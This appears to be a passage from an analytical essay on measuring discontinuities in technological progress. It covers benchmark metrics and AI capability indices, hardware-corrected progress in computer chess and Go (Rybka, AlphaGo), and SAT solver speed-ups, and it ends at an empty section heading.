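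Sometimes we can measure a jump by how long others take to catch up, which requires no guess about the earlier trend. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead on length, and it took 41 years for a longer ship to appear. Its record for gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, lasted 43 years. Both periods are about a tenth of the 416-year lead that the exponential trend gives for the ship's size.

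Nobody knows when the older methods would have reached AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%, because its rivals quickly copied it and hardly anyone in the contest kept working on the older methods. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, the same general kind of system as AlexNet. The best of the older methods had an error rate of 26.2% in 2012, well above the 23.4% to 23.8% that the earlier trend implied. One year's result on a changed test proves little, but it suggests that the older methods were improving more slowly. If so, AlexNet was further ahead than the calculation indicates.

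A related contest with a longer history could give a better estimate of the earlier rate. The obvious candidate is PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition contest that began in 2005, five years before ImageNet's. Its tests included detection, in which a system must find each object in a picture and draw a box around it. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes a detector built on a convolutional network that scored 53.7% on the 2010 version of the test, compared with 35.1% for the most similar earlier system, which used the same method to pick out regions of the picture.

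That is a gain of 18.6 points. If the older score was a year old and detection had been improving by less than about 1.7 points a year, the jump would be at least ten years. But 35.1% was the score of the closest comparison and may not have been the record, and a higher record would make the jump smaller. Anyone using this series would first have to assemble the record for each year on the same test images.

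PASCAL VOC is also an imperfect substitute for ImageNet. It had 20 kinds of object, compared with ImageNet's thousand, and its 2010 collection had 19,737 images, compared with 1.46 million. Older methods may have been improving at different rates on the two. A longer series makes the estimated rate less noisy, but a rate estimated from PASCAL VOC may not apply to ImageNet.

Researchers can also pool many short series and estimate a typical rate of improvement from all of them, as statistical models of large benchmark collections do. One odd result in 2011 would then matter far less, provided that image recognition had been improving about as fast as the other tasks in the pool.

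## How the choice of metric creates or removes a jump

Pooling results from different tests requires a common scale, and the choice of scale affects how sudden a result looks. AlexNet's jump doubled when AI Impacts used the reciprocal of the error rate instead of the error rate. Other choices of metric can have much larger effects.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

Equal improvements in ability can move a benchmark score a lot in the middle of its range and hardly at all near the ends. Researchers often correct for this by converting scores to log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

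$$\text{log odds} = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A score of 50% has log odds of zero. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, about 18 times as much, because the number of errors halves. The table shows three invented records on both scales, each with three yearly results followed a year later by a leap.

| Scores | Same scores in log odds | Discontinuity in points | Discontinuity in log odds |
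|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, then 20% | −4.6, −3.9, −3.5, then −1.4 | 16 years | 2.7 years |
| 40%, 45%, 50%, then 70% | −0.4, −0.2, 0, then 0.8 | 3.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 90%, 91%, 92%, then 99% | 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, then 4.6 | 6.0 years | 16.6 years |

The scales nearly agree in the middle. Near the bottom, log odds remove a moderate discontinuity, and near the top they create one.

Log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and using them assumes that those are the real limits of the test. Ho and colleagues point out that guessing alone gets 25% on a test with four options per question, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even the best model below 100%. Suppose that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, so that a perfect system would score 95%. An improvement from 90% to 94% adds 0.55 to the ordinary log odds, but it adds 1.65 if we use 95% as the maximum. The size of a jump on a nearly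 saturated benchmark can therefore depend on how many errors the benchmark contains.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Some researchers reported that language models gained abilities suddenly as they grew, failing a task completely until they reached a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness often came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement can look abrupt.

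For example, suppose a model does long sums, and its chance of getting each digit right rises by 10 percentage points a year. If errors in different digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance for one digit raised to the power of the number of digits.

| Year | One digit right | All 10 digits right | All 20 digits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
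| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% | 12.2% |

Measured against a straight-line trend, the year 5 result is exactly on time for single digits, 5.8 years early for ten-digit answers and 28 years early for twenty-digit answers. An exponential trend would remove both jumps, so the choice of metric matters here only because the trend was assumed to be a straight line.

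A pass mark can turn smooth progress into a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly with model size, on a benchmark that reports only whether the score is above a threshold. The reported result goes straight from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold. If the jump is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, it is infinitely large, because that rate was zero.

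The strict score may still be closer to what the user cares about, since someone who needs the total of a column of figures gets little from an answer with 18 of its 20 digits right. The digit-by-digit score is better for forecasting, because it shows progress while the strict score is still near zero.

Later work found that graded scoring does not remove every sudden change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams. Its graded scores included the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Like plain accuracy, both started to improve once the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This result is better evidence of a real starting point than of a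 jump in level, because a flat score that starts to improve has changed slope.

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects that tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation still show jumps under graded scores. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to check how common jumps are. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic is the total rise of 85 points divided by the typical step of 10, or 8.5, which is below the cut-off for a jump. The calculation in years would miss this jump too. If the models had come out a year apart, the last would be 8.3 years ahead of a straight-line trend and only about a year ahead of an exponential one.

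Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that some jumps depend on chance in training. They trained small models to add numbers, repeating the training at each size with hundreds of random seeds, which change things like the model's starting values. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. The share of successful models mostly grew gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained under a graded score, so strict scoring had not created them.

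The same thing happened with a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The team reset its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies stayed near 0% on the exam because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. A version three times as large reached about that level or better every time. Training a frontier model many times would be too expensive, so a benchmark history usually contains one run of each model, and the date of a jump may depend partly on which run happened to succeed.

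### Features and purposes

A metric can also be prone to jumps because it covers only part of what people want. With this in mind, AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends into categories. It used "feature" for a desirable property that falls well short of the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship, and "performance measure" for something close to the purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. It also used "technical" for basic physical quantities, such as the energy of a particle, to separate them from usable products.

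| Type of metric | Trends | With a discontinuity | With a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 |

This is probably because a designer can improve one feature greatly by giving up others. For example, the atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per kilogram, but it did not clearly make explosions cheaper.

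The evidence is weak, however. If product features and performance measures were equally likely to jump, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about 5% of the time. This calculation also assumes the trends are independent, but eight of the product features are closely related measures of ship size and building height. Without those eight, the comparison is 5 of 8 against 2 of 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

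A narrow AI benchmark resembles a feature. SWE-bench Verified, for example, checks whether a model's software repair passes a set of tests. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed. Passing the tests is only part of what makes a repair useful, so a jump in the pass rate need not mean an equal jump in useful work. If the pattern in the catalog holds for AI, we should expect more jumps on individual benchmarks than in overall usefulness.

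### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, reduces the dependence on any one test by combining many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns log odds into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

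A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks connect the two ends of the scale.

Epoch AI publishes the index on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Claude Fable 5, released in June, has the highest score in its data up to August 2026, at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). The record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

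The arrival of reasoning models was a small discontinuity on this scale. The first reasoning model to set a record, o1-mini, scored 136.6, twelve weeks after the best earlier model scored 130.0. That was about eleven months ahead of a trend of 6 points a year, and two years ahead of the 3 points a year by which records rose between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By June 2026, the record was more than three years ahead of the 6-point trend.

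A similar argument concerns Anthropic's internal version of the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's graph of it and found that a jump with the company's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the data quite well. This is compatible with METR's argument against a jump alone, because the slope also changes.

The index still depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a jump in those subjects could look like a jump in general ability.

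### METR's time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. That is how long a skilled person would need, and the model may take much less time.

To estimate a horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. Researchers usually plot horizons on a log scale. On a linear scale, steady doubling would produce discontinuities. If the horizon doubled every seven months and we compared each yearly result with a straight line through the first result and the previous one, the year-six result would come more than ten years ahead of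 the line, and the gap would keep growing.

Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, which makes progress 1.75 times as fast on the log scale. They found a similar speed-up with their own index, which is strongly correlated with the other measure. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures draw heavily on tasks that AI companies have worked to get better at.

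Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of the four measures in its study. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the S-shaped curve almost guarantees a straight line on the log scale, because each additional task that a model solves raises the horizon by a similar factor. This could explain why individual results look orderly, but not how quickly models solve additional tasks, so a shorter doubling time is still informative. Finding tasks long enough for the best models is a more serious difficulty. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*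 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p* over text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually came next. This measure has no pass/fail threshold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code and proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that produced major results in mathematics.

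Cotra and Denain fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's models, leaving out an unreleased one, and found the sevenfold change of slope in February 2026. The size of the change depends heavily on the slow period before it. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, as much as the earlier line falls in more than three and a half years, so the earlier line seems to average a fast start with a long period of little progress. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to Pachocki's post in November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to at most 0.76, or about 0.04 a year, which is roughly twice the slope of the earlier line rather than seven times.

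gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then a model of around March 2026 brought two years of research into use at once. In that case, much of the steep decline would be catching up. gw presents this as the explanation to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true.

Pretraining loss also misses some jumps entirely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a much higher 149.

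Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress is missed by measuring only loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the record ECI score, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The proportion may be different for the leading companies' private models.

A jump in one metric can also be missing from another. OpenAI's loss started falling seven times as fast in February 2026, but the ECI record rose at about 15 points a year between December 2025 and June 2026, close to its usual 14. This is the sharpest break in the loss record, and so far the ECI data has no break of similar size, although four months is a short time for a change in pretraining to show up in released models.

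### Why testing single results misses a change of slope

The calculation of a discontinuity judges one result at a time. If progress becomes *k* times as fast and results arrive *t* years apart, each new result is early by:

$$(k-1)\,t \text{ years}$$

If a record's yearly rate of improvement doubles, each new annual result arrives only one year earlier than the old rate would predict from the previous result. Suppose a record rises by 10 units a year for ten years, from 0 to 100, and by 20 units a year after that. If we add each faster result to the earlier trend once it arrives, the second is only 0.83 years early and the third 0.71.

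Frequent results make a change of slope even harder to detect. Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. At a slope of 14 points a year, each gain arrives about ten weeks earlier than it would at 6 points a year. Records would have to be seven and a half years apart for this difference in slope to produce a ten-year discontinuity.

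Detecting a change of slope requires analyzing many results together. Ho and colleagues fit two connected lines, estimate from the data where they meet, and compare their slopes. In simulations with moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no change, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If one period in five contained a doubling and the method detected every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct.

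On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Ho and colleagues had set the threshold for an acceleration at 2, so the break narrowly missed it. The break also came five months before the first reasoning models were released, so its estimated date is poor evidence about the cause.

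## Correcting a record for computing power: chess and Go

A program may gain hundreds of rating points by moving to a much faster computer, even if nobody has improved the program. Games are useful for separating the effect of faster hardware from that of better programs, because a program can play against a copy of itself that has less computing time.

### Subtracting the hardware

To correct a rating for compute, we measure how many Elo points a doubling of compute is worth, count the doublings between the two systems, and subtract:

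$$\text{gain from software} = \text{Elo gain} - \text{Elo per doubling} \times \log_2(\text{compute ratio})$$

Suppose the record rises from 2,000 to 2,400, and the new program runs on hardware eight times as fast. That is three doublings in speed. If each doubling adds 60 points, hardware accounts for 180 points of the gain and software for the other 220.

The difficult part is the figure of 60. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured it for Stockfish 8, a leading chess program. Hippke made it play against a copy with half as much compute per move, then halved the compute again, twelve times in all. Here are the results in groups of four halvings:

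| Positions searched per move | Elo lost | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 97 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 403 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 899 | 225 |

Computer chess enthusiasts often assume that each doubling of computing power adds about 70 points. That rule would subtract 280 points for any four doublings, but the hardware added only 97 points over the top four and 899 over the bottom four. Single steps are noisy: Hippke's first halving lowered the rating by 14 points over 100 games, and chance alone could easily move that result by more than 14 points. The overall curve is much clearer than any one step, but it differs between programs. The gain per doubling fell below 70 points at about 4 million positions per move for Houdini 3, from 2013, and at about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

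### The 2008 jump in computer chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests programs on standard hardware, but it sometimes changes the standard, so its list still needs correction. From 2001 to 2007, the year-end leaders all ran on the same type of 1,200 MHz computer. In 2008, the association moved to a machine with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. In the same year, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the top rating rose from 2,935 to 3,238.

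The record had risen by 56.7 points a year since 1984, so the gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves about four years, which is the discontinuity listed in the AI Impacts catalog.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from software. The average program on the list gained about 120 points when the hardware changed, which is a reasonable estimate of the hardware's contribution. Two other rating lists also jumped at about that time without changing their hardware, so the new Rybka must have been much stronger as well. The Swedish jump was larger than theirs by roughly the same 120 points. Subtracting those points from the Swedish jump leaves about 183 for software.

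We also have to correct the old rate of 56.7 points a year before dividing 183 by it, because faster hardware contributed to that rate too. We can use the years from 2001 to 2007, when the hardware stayed the same and the record rose by 37.7 points a year.

| Correction | Gain | Earlier yearly rate | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 56.7 | 4.3 years |
| Jump only | 183 | 56.7 | 2.2 years |
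| Jump and trend | 183 | 37.7 | 3.9 years |

Correcting only Rybka's jump for computing power halves its lead over the earlier trend, but correcting the trend as well leaves that lead almost unchanged. The new hardware helped cause the jump in Elo points, but it barely affects how far ahead of its time Rybka was.

The other two lists are open to some doubt. A member of the team behind one of them told Grace that its later jumps probably came from experiments with the rating method, and the ratings of all the top programs on the other were lowered by around 200 points in 2012. Hippke, answering a reader's question, said the 2008 jump was an artifact of the Swedish list and did not appear in similar lists. Grace's account seems more reliable to me than Hippke's brief reply because it is based on archived copies of all three lists.

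The lead didn't last, whatever its cause. The top Swedish rating was 3,241 at the end of 2013, only three points higher than in 2008. The old trend would have reached about 3,275 by then.

### How much of the progress came from hardware

Over four decades, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, and Grace found the evidence consistent with hardware supplying about half of that, though the estimate is very noisy. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of the program Belle against each other and found that searching one level deeper was worth about 200 points. An extra level takes about six times the speed, so this comes to 77 points per doubling. Comparisons of Rybka versions gave only 30 to 60 points for doubling the number of processors. If compute doubled every two years, hardware would account for 30% of the progress at 30 points per doubling and 77%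 at 77 points.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap equal to one extra move for the weaker player at the start. Doubling the compute added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, and Grace again attributed around half of the improvement to hardware. The data are worse than for chess, because people could run their programs on any machine and tended to bring better machines to important tournaments. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement across chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration to computing power.

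Hardware and software improved together, so it's hard to separate their effects from historical trends. It's better to change one and hold the other fixed. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) took Stockfish 8 and reduced its compute to imitate older machines. By this estimate, the program would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994. Kasparov actually lost in 1997, to Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. When Hippke repeated the work in 2021, using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of a general speed rating, the estimate changed from 1994 to 1997. PC programs of the time reached that level only in about 2006, so the better software would have brought the date forward by roughly nine years.

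Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) ran the test in the other direction. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good PC processors had become only about eight times as fast over those years. With eight times the compute, the old version gained 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a public rating list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, where versions play only each other. All the games were very short, and the share of the gap closed by extra compute could differ in longer ones.

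Older programs are harder to test because they lose almost every game. Rebel 6.0, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games it played against a modern Stockfish. From the two programs' list ratings, Hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games, so measuring the gap would take an enormous number of games.

Christiano (2021) pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that the two directions also measure different things. One test, at the old program's level, measures the factor by which the new program cuts the compute needed to match the old one. This factor is called a compute-equivalent gain. The reverse test, at the new program's level, also includes the work that programmers did to adapt their software to bigger computers.

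Christiano later compared a modern engine with Fritz, the world computer chess champion of 1995. Modern software would have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000. For matching the level of play reached in 2015, however, software looks far more important, because no practical amount of compute would make Fritz that strong.

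### AlphaGo's lead

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, combined the tree search that other Go programs used with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. In October 2015, it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. DeepMind also ran a tournament between AlphaGo and earlier programs:

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
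| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |
| GnuGo | 1 | 0 | 431 |

CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics chips, which run neural networks much faster. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against the other programs. It also won 77% of the games in which it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones.

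Some commentators' claim that AlphaGo was a decade ahead of the trend rests on expert guesses, not on the past rate of improvement. They drew it from DeepMind's statement that people had believed this achievement to be at least a decade away. To measure the jump in years, we need to convert Grace's trend of one stone a year into Elo points. DeepMind equates one amateur rank, roughly a stone, with 230 points. Its handicap games suggest a lower figure of about 150, since four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points. The table gives AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone in years, after subtracting one year for the time that passed.

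| Earlier rate of progress | One machine | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| One stone a year, 230 points each | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |
| One stone a year, 150 points each | 5.4 years | 7.1 years |
| Half a stone a year, 230 points each | 7.4 years | 9.5 years |
| Half a stone a year, 150 points each | 11.8 years | 15.1 years |

We include the slower rate because progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, although the figure of half a stone is only an illustration. AlphaGo was not a moderate discontinuity when measured against Grace's long-run trend, but it may have been one against a slower recent trend.

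### Did AlphaGo beat the trend for its compute?

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued soon after the match that AlphaGo's lead looked less sudden given its resources. Its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, more than any earlier Go program on record. Brundage thought that comparing it with Crazy Stone mixed up two records, one for small projects with little hardware and one for large projects with a lot of it. He also thought it was unclear how much AlphaGo had improved on earlier programs at equal compute.

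Brundage also noted that rivals were improving quickly. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 had climbed two or three ranks within months, and an experimental Zen with neural networks briefly reached a rank above the old one in January 2016. That result came after AlphaGo's match, so it can't be part of the earlier trend, but it suggests that other programs would soon have closed some of the gap. As for the missing decade, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counted as one year off.

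DeepMind's own hardware tests weaken the argument about the giant cluster. Moving from one machine to the distributed version multiplied the processors by more than 20 and added 250 Elo points, or about 55 per doubling. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that exponential growth in hardware produced only linear growth in Elo, or even less, in these tests. On one machine, AlphaGo already led Crazy Stone by 961 points. Even with a single GPU and two seconds per move, its rating of 2,181 was 252 points above Crazy Stone's.

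One machine with eight GPUs is still more powerful than Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs. There is no obvious way to convert GPUs to CPUs, so the next table counts each GPU as 10, 50 or 100 CPUs. It subtracts 100 points for every doubling over Crazy Stone's hardware.

| One GPU counts as | Lead left, one machine | Lead left, distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CPUs | 761 | 558 |
| 50 CPUs | 580 | 382 |
| 100 CPUs | 488 | 291 |

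AlphaGo still leads by at least 291 points in every case, and subtracting 100 points per doubling is probably too much at this scale. To convert these leads into years, we also have to correct the trend, as with Rybka. If half of the earlier progress came from hardware and a stone is worth 230 Elo points, software was adding about 115 points a year, and AlphaGo was between 1.5 and 5.6 years early. If a stone is worth 150 points, the range is 2.9 to 9.1 years. Brundage was right that the raw comparison exaggerates the improvement in Elo points, but AlphaGo still seems to have been ahead of the trend when both are corrected for computing power.

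### Whether training should count

These figures cover only the compute that AlphaGo used while playing. DeepMind had also trained its networks on 50 GPUs for about four weeks, or about 1,450 GPU-days. The single-machine version would have to play nonstop for six months to use as much GPU time. The training total excludes the compute used to generate 30 million practice games.

The argument for counting training compute is that much of the playing strength came from it. A commenter on Christiano's post gives the example of KataGo, a later Go program. Running on a single CPU core with almost no search, KataGo plays at a strong amateur level that the old programs could not reach even on large clusters. If we count only the compute used during play, nearly all of that improvement looks like better software, but the commenter attributes most of it to hardware that made training practical.

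However, older programs also took uncounted work to develop. People wrote their knowledge of the game into them by hand over many years, and Stockfish's developers check changes by playing thousands of fast games, which nobody includes in Stockfish's compute. Someone deciding which program to run on a laptop can ignore training, since somebody else has already done it. But anyone asking whether AlphaGo came early because of a new idea should count training, because a lab with the same idea and far less hardware could not have built AlphaGo.

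Brundage's forecast about Atari games was right or wrong depending on whether the compute used in training is taken into account. Researchers score Atari programs as a percentage of a professional tester's performance, and Brundage predicted that the best median score would reach 300% to 500% by the end of 2017. The best was about 150% in 2016, and a system called Ape-X raised it to 434%, so the forecast came true. But Ape-X used far more compute than earlier systems. The best score Brundage knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%, and on that basis the forecast was false. Marc Bellemare, an expert Brundage consulted, said such comparisons partly measure how much hardware researchers have.

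### Programs that need new hardware

The correction assumes that both programs could run on either machine. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built around a neural network, weakens faster than Stockfish 8 as hardware slows down, and that some old machines may be unable to run it at all. This is one reason to use Stockfish 8 for such tests rather than a later version, since Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020.

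Training sets a stricter limit. On hardware a thousand times slower than DeepMind's, AlphaGo's four weeks of training would have taken about 80 years. Nobody could have made AlphaGo in the 1990s, so there is no sensible answer to how well it would have played then.

Old programs may also be unable to use new machines. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processors became useful in Go again only after 2006, when programmers adopted UCT, a search method they could easily split between many processors. Doubling compute therefore helped more after UCT than before it, so part of the apparent gain from hardware depended on a new method.

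For AlphaGo, the remaining test is to estimate how an old program would perform on the new hardware. Crazy Stone did not use GPUs, so on AlphaGo's single machine it would have gained only from having 48 CPUs instead of 32. At 100 points per doubling, that is worth about 58 points. AlphaGo's remaining lead would be just over 900 points, compared with 488 if we count every GPU as 100 CPUs.

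## Smooth and uneven progress in SAT solving, factoring and physics simulation

A chess rating sums up a program's play in a single number. In some other areas of computing, we can also compare progress across individual problems. Grace's 2013 study covers three of these areas alongside chess and Go.

SAT, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A)" is true if A is false and B is true. Engineers turn many practical tasks, such as checking a chip design for errors, into SAT problems and run programs called solvers on them.

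Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. It is easy for 15 but takes an enormous amount of computation when the primes have more than a hundred digits each, and RSA encryption relies on that difficulty.

Physics simulations calculate how systems such as the hot gas in a fusion reactor behave. A better method gets an equally good answer with less computation.

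### Timings from three SAT competitions

SAT solvers compete every year or two on a shared set of problems. Grace analysed the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions, which produced 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems. The problems were industrial, handcrafted or random.

Of the industrial and handcrafted problems, 189 appeared in two consecutive competitions and had at least one solution. For each one, Grace divided the fastest time in the later competition by the fastest time two years earlier. The ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so a problem was about as likely to take a tenth of its old time as nine tenths. The fastest time changed by less than 1% for about 6% of the problems, and a few problems took two to ten times longer.

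The average ratio was 0.65, which means that solving times fell by 19% a year. Grace's summary gives a lower range of 5–15% a year, but most of the averages in the detailed results are higher:

| Yearly fall in solving time | 2007–09 | 2009–11 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industrial and handcrafted problems | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| Those that first took under 1 second | 8% | 21% | 9% |
| Those that first took 1 to 100 seconds | 12% | 21% | 14% |
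| Those that first took over 100 seconds | 16% | 43% | 24% |
| Random problems, 25th percentile of times | 6% | 31% | 12% |
| Random problems, 75th percentile of times | 23% | 45% | 29% |

Solving times generally improved more for slow problems than for quick ones. The difference was greatest at the 25th percentile of the random problems, where problem types that had taken under a second took 57% longer two years later, while those that had taken over 100 seconds took 88% less time.

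Progress was much faster in the second period. The competition changed its computers in 2011, but Grace thought the new hardware probably explained only part of the difference. The second period also had a larger share of slow problems, 73% compared with 53%. If we reweight its results to match the first period's mix, solving times still fall by 32% a year, so the change in mix explains little of the difference.

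The estimated rate of decline also depends on the type of average. If the ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their ordinary mean would be 0.5, a fall of 29% a year, while their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, would be about 0.37, a fall of 39% a year.

### How jumps disappear in an average

The time needed to solve a single problem can fall very suddenly. Grace reproduces timings that the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva collected for nine problems. On one, the 1994 solver Posit took 311 seconds and the 1996 solver Grasp took 0.02 seconds, which is about 15,000 times faster. Several other problems went from unsolved after half an hour to solved within a minute, but no solver up to 2008 could solve two of the nine. Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, so they are not typical.

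Jumps like these can add up to a smooth average if they happen at different times. Suppose that four problems each take 1,000 seconds, and that each becomes ten times faster in a different year:

| Year | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | Problem D | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 562 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 316 |
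| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 178 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All of the progress on each problem comes in a single jump, but the geometric mean falls by a steady 44% a year. Someone who saw only the last column could not tell that there had been any jumps.

Real jumps don't take turns so neatly, but a large number of problems has much the same effect. Suppose that each problem has a 10% chance each year of becoming ten times faster, independently of the others. The average gain is then 0.1 on a base-10 log scale, and the standard deviation of the yearly gain for *n* problems is:

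$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is three times the average gain for one problem, so progress is extremely uneven. For 100 problems, it is less than a third of the average gain, and only about one year in 500 has at least twice the usual progress.

This works only if the jumps are independent. If one new method made all 100 problems ten times faster in the same year, the average would jump tenfold. Grace's data on CPLEX, a program that businesses use for planning and scheduling, suggest that this happens to some extent. Although successive versions ran on the same 1,852 problems, apparently on the same hardware, some brought more than five times as much progress as others.

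### Thirty years of SAT winners on the same machines

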